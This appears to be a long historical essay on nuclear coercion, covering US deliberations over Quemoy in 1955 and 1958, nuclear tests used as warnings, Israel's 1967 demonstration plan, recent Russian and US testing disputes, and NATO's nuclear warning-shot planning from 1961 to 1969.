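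Eisenhower rejected the majority's advice that September, remarking that they were talking about the threshold of a third world war. By the following March he had moved closer to their view. According to Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, Dulles told him on 6 March that holding Quemoy and Matsu "would require the use of atomic weapons", and Eisenhower agreed that the islands had to be defended. By contrast, Field Marshal John Harding, the head of the British army, had thought that the Communists would not attack while the American Seventh Fleet controlled the sea and air, because they could not supply troops once they had landed.

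The targets under discussion were airfields, guns and troops on the mainland opposite the islands. On 10 March Radford told the National Security Council that American forces lacked the air bases for an effective conventional attack on China. The next day Eisenhower said he wanted to help the Nationalists defend themselves first, then intervene with conventional weapons if necessary, and use nuclear weapons only as a last resort, after telling the allies.

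In public, Eisenhower sounded much more willing to use nuclear weapons. On 16 March he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The remark alarmed allies but contained no demand or deadline. He was addressing Americans as well as Beijing, because Dulles thought the public needed to be prepared for nuclear use. When the question came up again a week later, Eisenhower deliberately gave a rambling answer about how unpredictable war was.

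On 23 April Zhou Enlai offered to negotiate, speaking at a conference of Asian and African states at Bandung, and the shelling soon died down. Eisenhower's remarks may have contributed, but so may China's wish to appear peaceful at the conference and Washington's willingness to talk. It is also unclear whether China had intended to invade Quemoy at that point. American threats were among Mao Zedong's reasons for approving a Chinese nuclear weapons programme in January 1955.

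### Quemoy, 1958

On 23 August 1958 the Communists fired some 40,000 shells at Quemoy and began a blockade. Much of what is known about the American response comes from a 63-page secret summary and a 691-page top secret study, both dated 1966. Morton Halperin wrote them while he was a Harvard academic and a consultant to RAND, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon. The government cut nuclear passages from the study before releasing it. Daniel Ellsberg had copied the whole study along with the Pentagon Papers, and he put it on his website in 2017, according to the National Security Archive (2021). It attracted wide attention only when he took it to the New York Times in 2021.

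The Joint Chiefs had settled on a nuclear defence before the shelling began. After meeting them on 15 August, Christian Herter reported in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Herter to Secretary of State Dulles* that effective American intervention would require nuclear bombing of mainland bases. The strikes would begin with six to eight airfields near Amoy, the port opposite Quemoy, and if China persisted, they might have to go much deeper, as far north as Shanghai. According to History News Network's *Eisenhower Advisers Discussed Using Nuclear Weapons in China*, General Nathan Twining, Radford's successor as chairman, spoke of bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons, which is roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

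The plan was partly coercive. One version called for nuclear strikes, then a pause in which planners hoped the enemy would desist, then more strikes if it did not. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar sequence, in which five B-47 bombers on alert at Guam would attack airfields if earlier nuclear strikes on troops failed to make China lift the blockade. The pause would have given Beijing a chance to comply, but the first strikes were still meant to disable the forces around Quemoy. The available weapons were also poorly suited to escalation in small steps, because two of the three types of bomb at Guam had yields in the megaton range and were better suited to cities than to airfields.

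#### The reply that planners expected

The chiefs told Herter that the deeper strikes would probably bring nuclear retaliation against Taiwan, Okinawa and perhaps other places. Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, was more alarmed. In a memorandum of 13 August, introduced in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Mr. Herter* (1995), he described war plans that led automatically to strikes on Shanghai and Canton and to "millions of non-combatant casualties". An intelligence estimate quoted in Unredacted's *This would be the signal for general nuclear war* (2010) predicted nuclear attacks on at least Taiwan and the Seventh Fleet. Under existing American strategy, those attacks would begin a general nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

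Hamann (2021), in *In 1958 US considered nuclear strike on China over Taiwan*, reports from the uncut study that military planners assumed the Soviet Union would retaliate with nuclear weapons and thought protecting Taiwan was worth it. Taiwan was also the most likely target of that retaliation, so the plan might well have destroyed the island it was meant to protect.

Halperin attributes the officials' willingness to how they described the stakes. Quemoy had no intrinsic importance to the United States. Officials could not measure what its loss would do to Taiwan's morale or American credibility, so they assumed the worst, and the National Security Council came to equate its loss with the collapse of the whole American position in the western Pacific. Had they made a more modest prediction, such as that Taiwan would be harder to defend, they would have had to ask how much harder and whether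 some other measure could make up for it.

Dulles questioned whether Washington was right to rely so heavily on nuclear weapons if allied hostility would stop it from using them outside Europe, except to answer a Soviet attack. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, replied that the United States was in a war of nerves, that other leaders would come to see the benefit of a nuclear counterattack, and that giving way would eventually lose the whole world.

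#### Eisenhower's condition

Eisenhower insisted that any fighting begin with conventional weapons. The National Security Archive (2008) found in a declassified air force history that the air force had expected to use nuclear weapons from the start. The Pacific commander had to order a conventional annex to the existing operations plan. On 6 September the chiefs asked for authority to approve American air support against mainland targets in an emergency, and the president refused. Andrew Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that such attacks, even conventional ones, would need Eisenhower's own approval.

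Eisenhower postponed the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. History News Network's account says he ruled them out, which goes too far. Halperin found that Eisenhower's comments and the papers he signed left other officials in little doubt that he was prepared to use them. His advisers had also told him that conventional intervention made sense only if nuclear weapons followed almost at once. By agreeing to conventional intervention, he kept the right to change his mind but made doing so harder, since American forces would already be fighting when the chiefs asked for the bombs. Halperin told the National Security Archive in 2021 that those forces could have fought for only a few hours without nuclear weapons.

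#### A threat that arrived late

Before it attacked on 23 August, Beijing did not know that the United States would fight for Quemoy. Herter had recommended a private warning through Soviet diplomats, but Dulles was away for most of the two weeks before the attack, and nobody else below the president was willing to commit the country. Halperin calls this the major American failure of communication in the crisis, because China began its probe believing that Washington might let Quemoy fall.

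A clear promise to defend the island would have warned Beijing, but it would also have angered Congress and the allies, and it might have encouraged Chiang to provoke a larger war. The administration therefore relied mostly on visible military movements, sending an additional carrier group and escorting supply convoys to within three miles of Quemoy. After 23 August these movements, together with public statements by Dulles and Eisenhower, made American involvement plain.

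The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also warned Eisenhower in a letter on 8 September that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Nationalists became better at landing supplies, and their pilots did well with American Sidewinder missiles. By 25 September American officials had concluded that the blockade could be broken. China announced a ceasefire on 6 October and later limited its shelling of the islands to odd-numbered days.

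### Why no strike followed

The military case for nuclear strikes was weak at Dien Bien Phu and stronger in the Taiwan Strait, where airfields were fixed, visible targets. But striking airfields would not by itself have supplied Quemoy with food or ammunition. Convoys and airdrops could do that, and once they worked, the president no longer had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing the island.

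Allied opposition mattered most in 1954, when Britain's refusal helped to prevent intervention of any kind. In 1958 Eisenhower defended Quemoy even though most allies opposed it. Their objections made him more cautious about how to fight, but it is hard to say whether they would have stopped a nuclear strike if Chinese forces had landed.

Fear of Soviet retaliation restrained civilian officials more than the Joint Chiefs, who had included retaliation in their plans. The moral objection is harder to trace. Eisenhower recalled long afterwards that he had told Cutler in 1954 that the United States could not use "those awful things" against Asians twice in less than ten years. But he was willing to consider using the same weapons against China in 1955 and 1958, so it is hard to treat this objection as a settled principle. Dulles usually described the problem in political terms, saying that hostile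 opinion might make the weapons unusable.

However, China did not invade Quemoy in either Taiwan crisis, so the United States never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Halperin wrote in 1966 that it had come "fairly close" to using tactical nuclear weapons. In 2021 he said that only China's decision not to invade had prevented a nuclear war. The earlier judgement is safer, since Eisenhower had reserved the final decision for himself and nobody knows what he would have decided.

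Most policymakers nevertheless concluded from 1958 that relying on nuclear threats had worked. This is hard to establish because Washington had also sent ships, supplied better missiles and reopened talks. Halperin said in 2021 that he still did not know for certain why Mao stopped. John F. Kennedy's administration drew a different lesson about the armed forces and re-equipped them for long conventional wars, but it did not rule out using nuclear weapons first.

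## Nuclear explosions that hit no enemy: tests as warnings and Israel's plan of 1967

The American plans of the 1950s targeted enemy troops and airfields, but governments have also tried to impress opponents with explosions that hit nobody, usually by testing a weapon on their own range. Nuclear powers have set off more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, most of them for technical reasons and without any demand. A test can coerce only if it settles a doubt the opponent has and the opponent knows what the tester wants. Most of the best-known attempts failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

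### Tests with an audience

In July 1946 the United States exploded two bombs of a little over 20 kilotons each among some 90 target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one in the air on the 1st and one under water on the 25th. The navy mainly wanted to know whether ships could survive. Washington also invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones, a few weeks after it had proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The first bomb missed its aiming point by about 650 metres and sank only five ships, which disappointed many of the guests. One Soviet observer, Simon Alexandrov, reportedly told an American scientist that the tests were meant to frighten the Soviets and that they were not afraid. Moscow rejected the American control plan and kept building its own bomb.

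The Soviet test of 30 October 1961 was closer to a threat. A bomber dropped a weapon of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Nikita Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, during the crisis over Western rights in Berlin, and the UN General Assembly had voted 87 to 11 to ask him not to go ahead. But the Western powers stayed in Berlin, and Khrushchev had already withdrawn his year-end deadline for a German peace treaty in the speech that announced the test. The explosion may have been partly a cover for that retreat.

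Western governments already believed that the Soviet Union could build very large weapons, but they had begun to doubt that it had enough missiles to reach the United States. The bomb also did nothing to remove that doubt, because it had to be carried by a slow, specially modified aircraft.

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. It claimed a total yield of nearly 60 kilotons, but many foreign seismologists put the figure closer to 10 to 20. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee cited China and Pakistan as his reasons in a letter to Bill Clinton. On 18 May his home minister, L. K. Advani, used the tests to back a demand that Pakistan recognize the new situation and give up its anti-India policy, especially in Kashmir. Pakistan replied with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. It claimed six explosions in all and a yield of about 40 kilotons on the first day, though foreign estimates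 were again much lower. The following spring Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, near Kargil. India drove them back without crossing the line itself. Pakistan's bomb was probably one reason for that restraint, along with India's wish for foreign support. If so, the 1998 tests helped deter India from widening the conflict, but they did not compel Pakistan to change its policy on Kashmir.

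North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 9 October 2006 and 3 September 2017, with the United States as the main audience. The yield rose from less than a kiloton to probably between 100 and 250 kilotons. The first test is the best case of one that gained something, because four months later Washington agreed to a deal that included fuel oil and steps to release frozen North Korean funds. But negotiators had been working on such a bargain before the test, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after it and after the later ones.

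In September 2017, after Donald Trump threatened at the United Nations to destroy North Korea, its foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said that Kim Jong Un might order a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. Every previous North Korean nuclear test had been underground. Firing a live warhead on a missile, probably over Japan, would have shown that the two worked together, which outsiders doubted. It would also have looked like an attack to anyone watching on radar until it came down. Kim never ordered the test, and in April 2018 he suspended testing before meeting Trump.

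### Israel, 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into Sinai, and many Israelis feared that their state would not survive a war. Colonel Yitzhak Yaakov headed the weapons department of the Israeli General Staff and, according to the Wilson Center's *Yitzhak "Ya’tza" Ya’akov*, was the army's senior liaison with the nuclear project. The historian Avner Cohen interviewed him in the summer of 1999. The transcript, *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 1999), appeared in 2017, four years after Yaakov's death.

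When the crisis began, Yaakov was visiting RAND in California, where he watched a war game in which Israel dropped a nuclear bomb on the Arabs. Back in Tel Aviv, General Rehavam Ze'evi told him to prepare everything he had. Israel had no bomb that an aircraft could carry, but it had an experimental device, which its makers called the "spider", and at least one plutonium core for it. In Somfalvi's *Israeli researcher refutes NYT report that Israel had nuclear bomb in '67*, Cohen describes a wild improvisation that nobody was certain would work.

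Yaakov drafted an operation order code-named Shimshon (Samson), and Ze'evi edited it. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, who was recovering from a breakdown, signed it without saying much. Two Super Frelon helicopters would carry the device and at most a platoon from Sayeret Matkal, the army's special operations unit, to a mountain about 920 metres high in eastern Sinai. The mountain was near Abu Ageila, where a large Egyptian force was stationed, and paratroopers would draw the Egyptians away. The team would have one night to assemble the device, then wait for orders in a canyon about a kilometre and a half away. Yaakov wondered whether the explosion would burn him at once or throw him into the air. Nobody rehearsed the operation, but Yaakov flew over the area to choose the site. The helicopter turned back early, he thought because Egyptian aircraft were taking off.

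The prime minister, Levi Eshkol, and the chief of staff both had to give the order to fire. They were to do so only if the Egyptian army had broken into Israel or Egypt had fired missiles, which Israeli planners feared would carry chemical warheads. (At one point in the interview Yaakov treats either event as enough, and at another he agrees that both had to happen.) The planners talked about a line around Ashdod, on the coast south of Tel Aviv, but the order left the judgement to Eshkol.

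Yaakov was clear that the explosion was meant to "create a new situation on the ground", not to kill Egyptians. He wanted the Egyptians to stop, or the great powers to step in and stop them. He also imagined a way to get the great powers to step in without an explosion. Israel could let a suspected American informant see the preparations, so that Washington would tell Moscow and Moscow would restrain Egypt. He thought Eshkol might have preferred this. South Africa's later plan to reveal or test a weapon in an emergency relied on similar reasoning about outside powers.

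Egypt could not have been sure that Israel had a working bomb. Unlike most tests, an explosion beside Egyptian troops while Israel was losing the war would have both removed that doubt and made Israel's demand obvious. But if Israel had only one device, the demonstration would have used up its arsenal, and any threat to use another would have been a bluff. When Cohen told Yaakov that having only one was problematic, Yaakov replied that this was not the issue, because nobody had planned it that way.

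On 5 June the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Yaakov and his colleagues waited in Tel Aviv for an alert and for the Egyptian missiles, but neither came. By the second day people were celebrating, and the operation lapsed. Yaakov then drove into Sinai to look for the missiles. He found the remains of chemical protective gear in an underground store, and a concrete ramp facing Tel Aviv that later turned out to be part of a naval radar base. One of the two conditions for firing was therefore based on a threat that Israel had greatly overestimated.

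Before the war ended, Yaakov also proposed an open test above ground, to demoralize the Arab states further and convince them that they could not conquer Israel. He gave a three-page paper to a small committee under Tzvi Tzur, a former chief of staff who was then running much of the defence ministry. He could not remember any reaction.

### How far others support Yaakov's account

The strongest support for the device comes from Elie Geisler, a radiation safety officer in the nuclear programme. In *The Israeli Nuclear Drama of May 1967* (Geisler, 2019), he recalls guarding a plutonium half-sphere in an old police fort near Gedera from 28 May and measuring its radiation twice a day. On 2 June, Colonel Yitzhak Yaakov demanded to take over the fort. Geisler refused. Yaakov returned the next morning with truckloads of cadets, and the two men's superiors then arranged a compromise. Geisler then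 heard about Yaakov's plan in general terms and understood that he would be on one of the helicopters. In 1999, Yaakov had named the same fort as the team's assembly point. But Cohen also collected Geisler's testimony, so it is not wholly independent evidence.

Tzur's account is a more independent check on Yaakov's. According to The Jerusalem Post, Tzur told a researcher at the Rabin Center that his committee had called in Dov Tamari, the commander of Sayeret Matkal, to prepare his men to transport an "object". A journalist reported Tzur's account in 2011, six years before Yaakov's interview appeared. Tzur added that the committee was discussing a possibility and that nobody thought of actually doing it. Shimon Peres hinted in his memoirs at a proposal that would have deterred the Arabs and prevented the war. That sounds like a demonstration before the war, rather than the last resort Yaakov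 described.

The evidence for the details is much weaker. The security authorities took Yaakov's copy of the order, and no other copy is public. He could not say exactly when he had returned to Israel. He had also written an unpublished, partly fictional manuscript about the affair, and Cohen sometimes supplied a detail, such as the second helicopter, and Yaakov agreed. Accounts also differ on the number of cores. Yaakov knew of one, Geisler thought there was plutonium for one or two, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Israel’s Secret Plan to Nuke the Egyptian Desert* (2017) describes two or three assembled devices. The Forward's *Did Israel Have Nuclear ‘Doomsday’ Plan In Six-Day War?* reports that Michael Oren, a historian of the war and then a government minister, rejected the story. Gross's *Israel had plutonium core ready to turn into nuke in ’67 war* notes that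 not all scholars of the war accept Cohen's view.

It seems safe to conclude that Israel hurriedly prepared a crude device and that some officers planned how to move it. The details about the mountain, the diversion and the conditions for firing come almost entirely from Yaakov. There is no good evidence that Eshkol ever considered giving the order, and Yaakov did not know whether Rabin had discussed the plan with Eshkol.

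### The Russian proposals of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, suggested a thermonuclear explosion high above Siberia as a warning to the West. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that Russia had not abandoned its moratorium on testing. The following May, Dmitry Suslov, a member of the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy in Moscow, made a more careful proposal. Stars and Stripes (2024) quotes him as recommending a "demonstrative (i.e. non-combat) nuclear explosion" to prove that Russia was ready to escalate. He wanted Western governments to stop Ukraine from using their weapons against targets inside Russia. The Japan Times (2024) notes that he wrote a day after Vladimir Putin warned about the same subject, and that the council's ideas sometimes become policy.

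Suslov hoped that television pictures of a mushroom cloud would restore the fear of nuclear war. Angry Planet's *Russian Think Tank Says Moscow Should Detonate a Nuke* quotes him as calling that fear the only thing that had prevented wars between the great powers since 1945. Producing such a cloud would require an explosion in the open air rather than underground, which would break the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, to which Russia still belongs. Within days of Suslov's article, Washington allowed Ukraine to fire some American weapons into Russia, and Russia did not carry out a nuclear explosion.

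Moscow had already taken a smaller step in November 2023 by withdrawing its ratification of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. It said it would still not test unless the United States did. The United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it, so Russia could present the withdrawal as merely matching the American position.

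### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not that department, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners expected explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. According to MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), Trump gave as his reason that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing and he did not want the United States to be the only country that refrained. Within a week Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

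Eleven months later, on 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, announced an underground explosion in Nevada that used only chemical explosives (NNSA 2026). Scientists set them off in a large cavity to learn how to detect a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which the surrounding space muffles the shock. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reports the American claim that China carried out such a test at Lop Nur in 2020, which China denies. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said the experiment sent "a clear message" that America would never be outmatched.

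Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. In mid-November 2026 a senior Russian diplomat, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged the nuclear states to keep their voluntary moratoria but said it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests. Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, also reports that he warned Russia would respond proportionately to any test. The last nuclear explosion any government had announced by then was North Korea's, in September 2017.

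### What a broken pause would tell an opponent

A test shows that a device works, but it is weak evidence that a government would use the device on people, since a leader who would never do so can still order an explosion under a desert. A test may even suggest reluctance. If a government that is losing a war sets off a bomb where it hits no enemy, its opponent can reasonably suspect that it chose a dramatic gesture because it could not bring itself to do anything worse. A government also cannot make a demand with an explosion that nobody claims. The double flash that an American Vela satellite recorded in 1979 may have been such an explosion.

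The usual reply, that breaking a long pause in testing harms the sender and that bluffers avoid such harm, holds only if resolved governments mind the harm less than bluffing ones do. In the earlier example, the target starts with a belief of 0.30 that the sender is resolved, and resolved senders test half the time. If testing does little harm to the sender and irresolute senders test with probability 0.4, a test raises the belief only to about 0.35. If the harm from ending the pause cuts the irresolute senders' probability to 0.2 and leaves the resolved senders' unchanged, a test raises the belief to about 0.52. But if the harm halves both probabilities, a test again raises the belief only to about 0.35.

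Some of the drawbacks of testing probably do work that way. A government that expects to use nuclear weapons soon has less reason to worry about sanctions or an angry vote at the United Nations. Other drawbacks have little to do with resolve. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. That makes testing unattractive for the United States, which has carried out more than 1,000 tests, and attractive for China, which has announced 45. A Chinese test would therefore reveal less about China's willingness to fight than about its wish for better data.

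SCEEUS's *The Ladder of Nuclear Escalation* raises the possibility that Russia would test a nuclear weapon on the pretext that the United States was preparing to do so. Because this pretext would spare Moscow some of the blame, the test would be a weaker warning to Ukraine's supporters. A test without that pretext would be harder for them to dismiss, though they would still have to guess whether the next explosion would be over a city or at the same test site.

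## 1961 to 1989: Berlin, NATO and the nuclear warning shot

An opponent learns little from a government's test on its home range about what it would do in a war. From 1961 until the end of the Cold War, the United States and its European allies planned to fire a few nuclear weapons if Soviet forces were winning a war, then wait for Moscow's response. They agreed fairly early that NATO should have this option, but argued for much longer about what the weapons should hit. They had no good answer for what to do if Soviet forces kept advancing.

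### Berlin and the bargaining shot

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and its Western garrison was too small to hold it. In June 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which would then control the roads and air corridors to the city. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, the former secretary of state reasoned that if Khrushchev already believed that the United States was willing to use nuclear weapons and was not deterred, a threat to use them would not deter him either.

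Schelling offered an alternative in a July 1961 paper, *Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis*. He argued that if NATO used nuclear weapons at all, it should fire a few to convince the Soviet leaders that general war was closer than they had supposed, not to win a battle in Germany. NATO should choose each target for what the Soviet leaders would infer from it. A target inside the Soviet Union would matter because of its location, whatever it contributed to the fighting. Schelling also wanted the president to control every weapon closely, since a commander who fired extra ones for sound tactical reasons would confuse the message. Kennedy read the paper that summer.

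By October 1961 the Kennedy administration had a four-phase plan, which became National Security Action Memorandum 109 (NSAM 109). If the Soviets or East Germans interfered with access to Berlin, the allies would first send a small probe up the autobahn and fighters to escort transport aircraft. If the route stayed blocked, they would turn to an economic embargo, naval harassment and the United Nations while they built up their forces. In the third phase they would attack with conventional forces in East Germany and perhaps blockade Soviet shipping. They would use nuclear weapons only in the fourth phase, first in selective attacks to show their will to use them, then in limited tactical strikes for military advantage, and finally in general war. NSAM 109 warned that limited nuclear action might bring a reply in kind or an unrestrained pre-emptive attack.

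Kennedy sent this sequence to General Lauris Norstad, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, in a White House letter of 20 October 1961. He asked Norstad to specify how he would control the selective nuclear attacks. Kennedy gave conventional forces as much weight as nuclear ones because he thought Moscow would believe in a nuclear response only if it saw that NATO would fight at a lower level first.

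Norstad disliked the idea of a fixed sequence. In draft instructions to his planners, which he sent to Kennedy on 16 November, Norstad (1961) wrote that the Soviets had at least as much say over timing as the West. The planners could therefore prepare a catalogue of plans but could not count on using them in any particular order. The smallest plan was a convoy of 120 men and 27 vehicles, including a bulldozer, with orders not to fire first. If it was stopped, the president might announce that he would arrive in West Berlin within 12 hours to meet Khrushchev. The catalogue also listed limited offensives, such as seizing high ground in the Thuringian Forest, and included "limited and selective use of nuclear weapons" among them. Norstad expected any of these operations to have served its purpose within hours. The Soviet reaction, which he wrote "may be prompt and total", would then decide whether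 general war followed.

According to Hattori (2009), Norstad told Kennedy on 10 January 1962 that he would not turn the American policy into specific instructions for allied staffs.

Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected to the fourth phase because he opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, records his fear that a few selective shots would tempt Moscow to launch a strategic attack. In October 1961 he argued that Washington should seriously consider a large-scale first strike instead. The National Security Archive notes that Kennedy and his staff briefly considered a limited first strike on Soviet military targets.

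### The reply that American analysts expected

In the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (19 October 1961), the intelligence agencies estimated how Moscow would respond to five kinds of nuclear use. They assumed that American and Soviet troops were already fighting on a small scale in East Germany, without nuclear weapons.

| American action | Soviet reply the analysts expected |
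|---|---|
| A nuclear test in the atmosphere, or a missile test with a live warhead | Propaganda or a similar harmless test, with no higher estimate of American will |
| A strike on an isolated military target outside the Soviet Union | Probably some military reply, perhaps nuclear; new talks possible but "by no means probable" |
| One unannounced strike on an isolated Soviet site, with American forces on the highest alert | Some chance of an immediate all-out attack; otherwise, most likely one nuclear weapon on an isolated American or NATO site |
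| A few low-yield weapons on Soviet troops in East Germany, or strikes on 25 airfields there | Probably a nuclear blow at allied forces or West Germany, with an offer of talks; possibly general war |
| Strikes on about 100 targets in the Soviet Union | General war, almost certainly |

The analysts thought that a harmless explosion in the middle of a battle might even suggest that Washington was bluffing. A strike on Soviet soil would persuade Moscow that the United States would run much greater risks, but it would also bring retaliation. (Their example of an isolated Soviet site was the Novaya Zemlya test range, where the Soviet Union exploded its 50-megaton bomb 11 days later.)

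They expected replies in kind because Soviet leaders would regard a settlement extracted by nuclear weapons as disastrous for their standing as a great power, even though having to raise their estimate of American resolve would make them want to stop the escalation. This loss of standing is the added harm from yielding in the earlier worked example, which can cancel the effect of a stronger signal.

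The air force's intelligence chief objected that the five cases left out more militarily useful restricted strikes. He said including them would have changed the results markedly. The agencies also doubted that Soviet leaders would let a crisis reach open fighting if they thought they controlled it. American officials made this forecast without access to Soviet plans, and the war it concerned never began.

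### BERCON BRAVO

Britain, France and the United States had their own Berlin planning staff, code-named LIVE OAK, which prepared the convoys and probes. On 9 November 1961 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, told the alliance's commanders to prepare larger operations to supplement those of LIVE OAK, according to NATO (1965). Norstad briefed the Council on the resulting plans in February 1962. The University of Toronto Libraries' *24 February 1962* quotes the Canadian delegate's report that these Berlin contingency plans, or BERCON, would apply only when the LIVE OAK plans had failed.

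The air plans in NATO's summary of March 1962 ran from armed escorts in the corridors to a major conventional battle for control of the sky over East Germany. BERCON BRAVO was the plan for a nuclear demonstration. NATO's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1962) covers two versions, a burst with no target and an air burst over a military target away from towns. NATO would tell the Soviets that the explosion was deliberate.

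Canada's delegation asked what a nuclear warning shot was for. The Standing Group, the committee of American, British and French officers that directed NATO's military planning, answered in another *Berlin Contingency Planning* paper that the shot's purpose was mainly "political and psychological". It was meant to show the Soviets that NATO was determined, and so obtain a political decision from them, rather than to have significant military value. Colonna (1962), writing for NATO's secretariat, circulated the answers on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

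BERCON BRAVO came close to what Schelling had recommended, but he wanted targets chosen for their effect on Soviet leaders, and a burst with no target beneath it is about the least alarming option. The plan also assumed that every NATO government had approved it beforehand, although the American analysts had predicted that most would by then be trying to talk Washington out of using nuclear weapons.

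In September 1962 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany gave NATO an agreed paper on the preferred sequence of military action. Stikker (1962) passed it to the other members in *Berlin Contingency Planning*. Berlin gave the alliance its first practice in planning graduated nuclear use. Maloney, a historian of the Berlin plans, regards them as the forerunner of the strategy NATO adopted five years later.

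### Who would give the order

The weapons were mostly American, and many would have exploded on the soil of allies who had none. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, traces how the alliance tried to give those allies a voice without letting them block a decision. Under the Athens Guidelines, which NATO approved in May 1962, the chance to consult depended on the attack:

1. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, there would be very little time to consult.
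2. If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult.
3. If it attacked in a more limited or ambiguous way that NATO's conventional forces could not hold, the Council had to discuss nuclear use first.

The guidelines set out no procedure for reaching a decision. Two months later Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, wrote that nobody had ever officially defined the exact procedures. Norstad thought the Council would make the final decision once the president released the weapons to him. During an exercise in 1966, his successor was asked what he did with requests to fire and said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

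France had resisted any move away from massive retaliation, the policy of answering even a conventional attack with an all-out nuclear one. After France left NATO's military command in 1966, the other allies set up the Nuclear Planning Group, in which seven defence ministers at a time discussed how the alliance might use its nuclear weapons. In 1968 the allies agreed to give special weight to the views of the country where the weapons would land, the country they would be fired from, and the countries that supplied the warheads or delivery systems. The agreement gave no one a veto, and the American and British leaders still decided whether to use their own weapons.

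### The options for first use

NATO adopted the strategy of flexible response in 1967. Under it, NATO would meet an attack with conventional forces first and, if they failed, escalate deliberately until the costs and risks outweighed whatever the attacker hoped to gain. The strategy confined nuclear targets to the sea, NATO territory and the Soviet Union's allies until the final stage, a massive nuclear attack that included the Soviet Union.

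In a paper for President Richard Nixon, William Rogers (1969), in *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue*, reviewed the Nuclear Planning Group's first studies. Together with the strategy document, they give the main choices for initial use:

- **A demonstrative shot** in the air or over an unpopulated area. By 1969 the ministers generally agreed that NATO should have this option but should aim at a real target instead of a remote area.
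- **Nuclear demolition charges and air-defence warheads** on or over NATO's own territory. Supporters called them plainly defensive and therefore less likely to provoke escalation. But most of the sites for the charges were near the border, so commanders would have needed permission very early, and Washington refused to give it in advance. West German interest cooled after officials studied the damage to Germany.
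- **Strikes at sea**, which might carry less risk of escalation than strikes on land. NATO already expected to win at sea, however, and ships rarely stay in one place long enough for ministers to approve an attack on them.
- **Battlefield strikes** on the advancing troops. None of the group's studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its stockpile without destroying most of Europe.
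- **Selective strikes on Warsaw Pact territory**, against airfields, bridges and supply routes in Eastern Europe or other military targets there.

The United States had written a paper on demonstrative use for the group's meeting in October 1968. It warned that the attacker might retaliate even against a very limited shot, and that the more clearly NATO signalled a mere demonstration, the less effect it would have. The other ministers accepted the point, but Rogers noted that they still tended to think using a few weapons was safer than using many.

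### From the 1969 guidelines to those of 1986

At the same meeting the ministers asked Britain and West Germany to draft political guidelines. The pairing made a compromise likely because Britain, unlike West Germany, had the advantages of owning nuclear weapons and being off the continent. By January 1969 the two governments still disagreed on whether to discuss giving commanders authority in advance, and on whether to limit yields and fallout according to where the weapons would land.

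The Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Defensive Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons by NATO (document DPC/D(69)58) followed in November 1969. They allowed NATO to use nuclear weapons first, on a limited scale, and treated the initial use mainly as a way to signal resolve. They did not require NATO to begin with a demonstration and gave no guidance on what to do if the attack continued. Ministers had already concluded that first use was not necessarily in NATO's interest but would not renounce it, for fear of weakening deterrence.

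During the 1970s the Nuclear Planning Group studied "follow-on use", a second round of strikes if the first failed. Its studies suggested that selective strikes might bring a local military advantage or a pause in the fighting, but that neither side could expect to gain if the Warsaw Pact replied on a similar or larger scale. This weakened the case for a warning shot, because a first strike persuades an opponent only if a second would leave it worse off.

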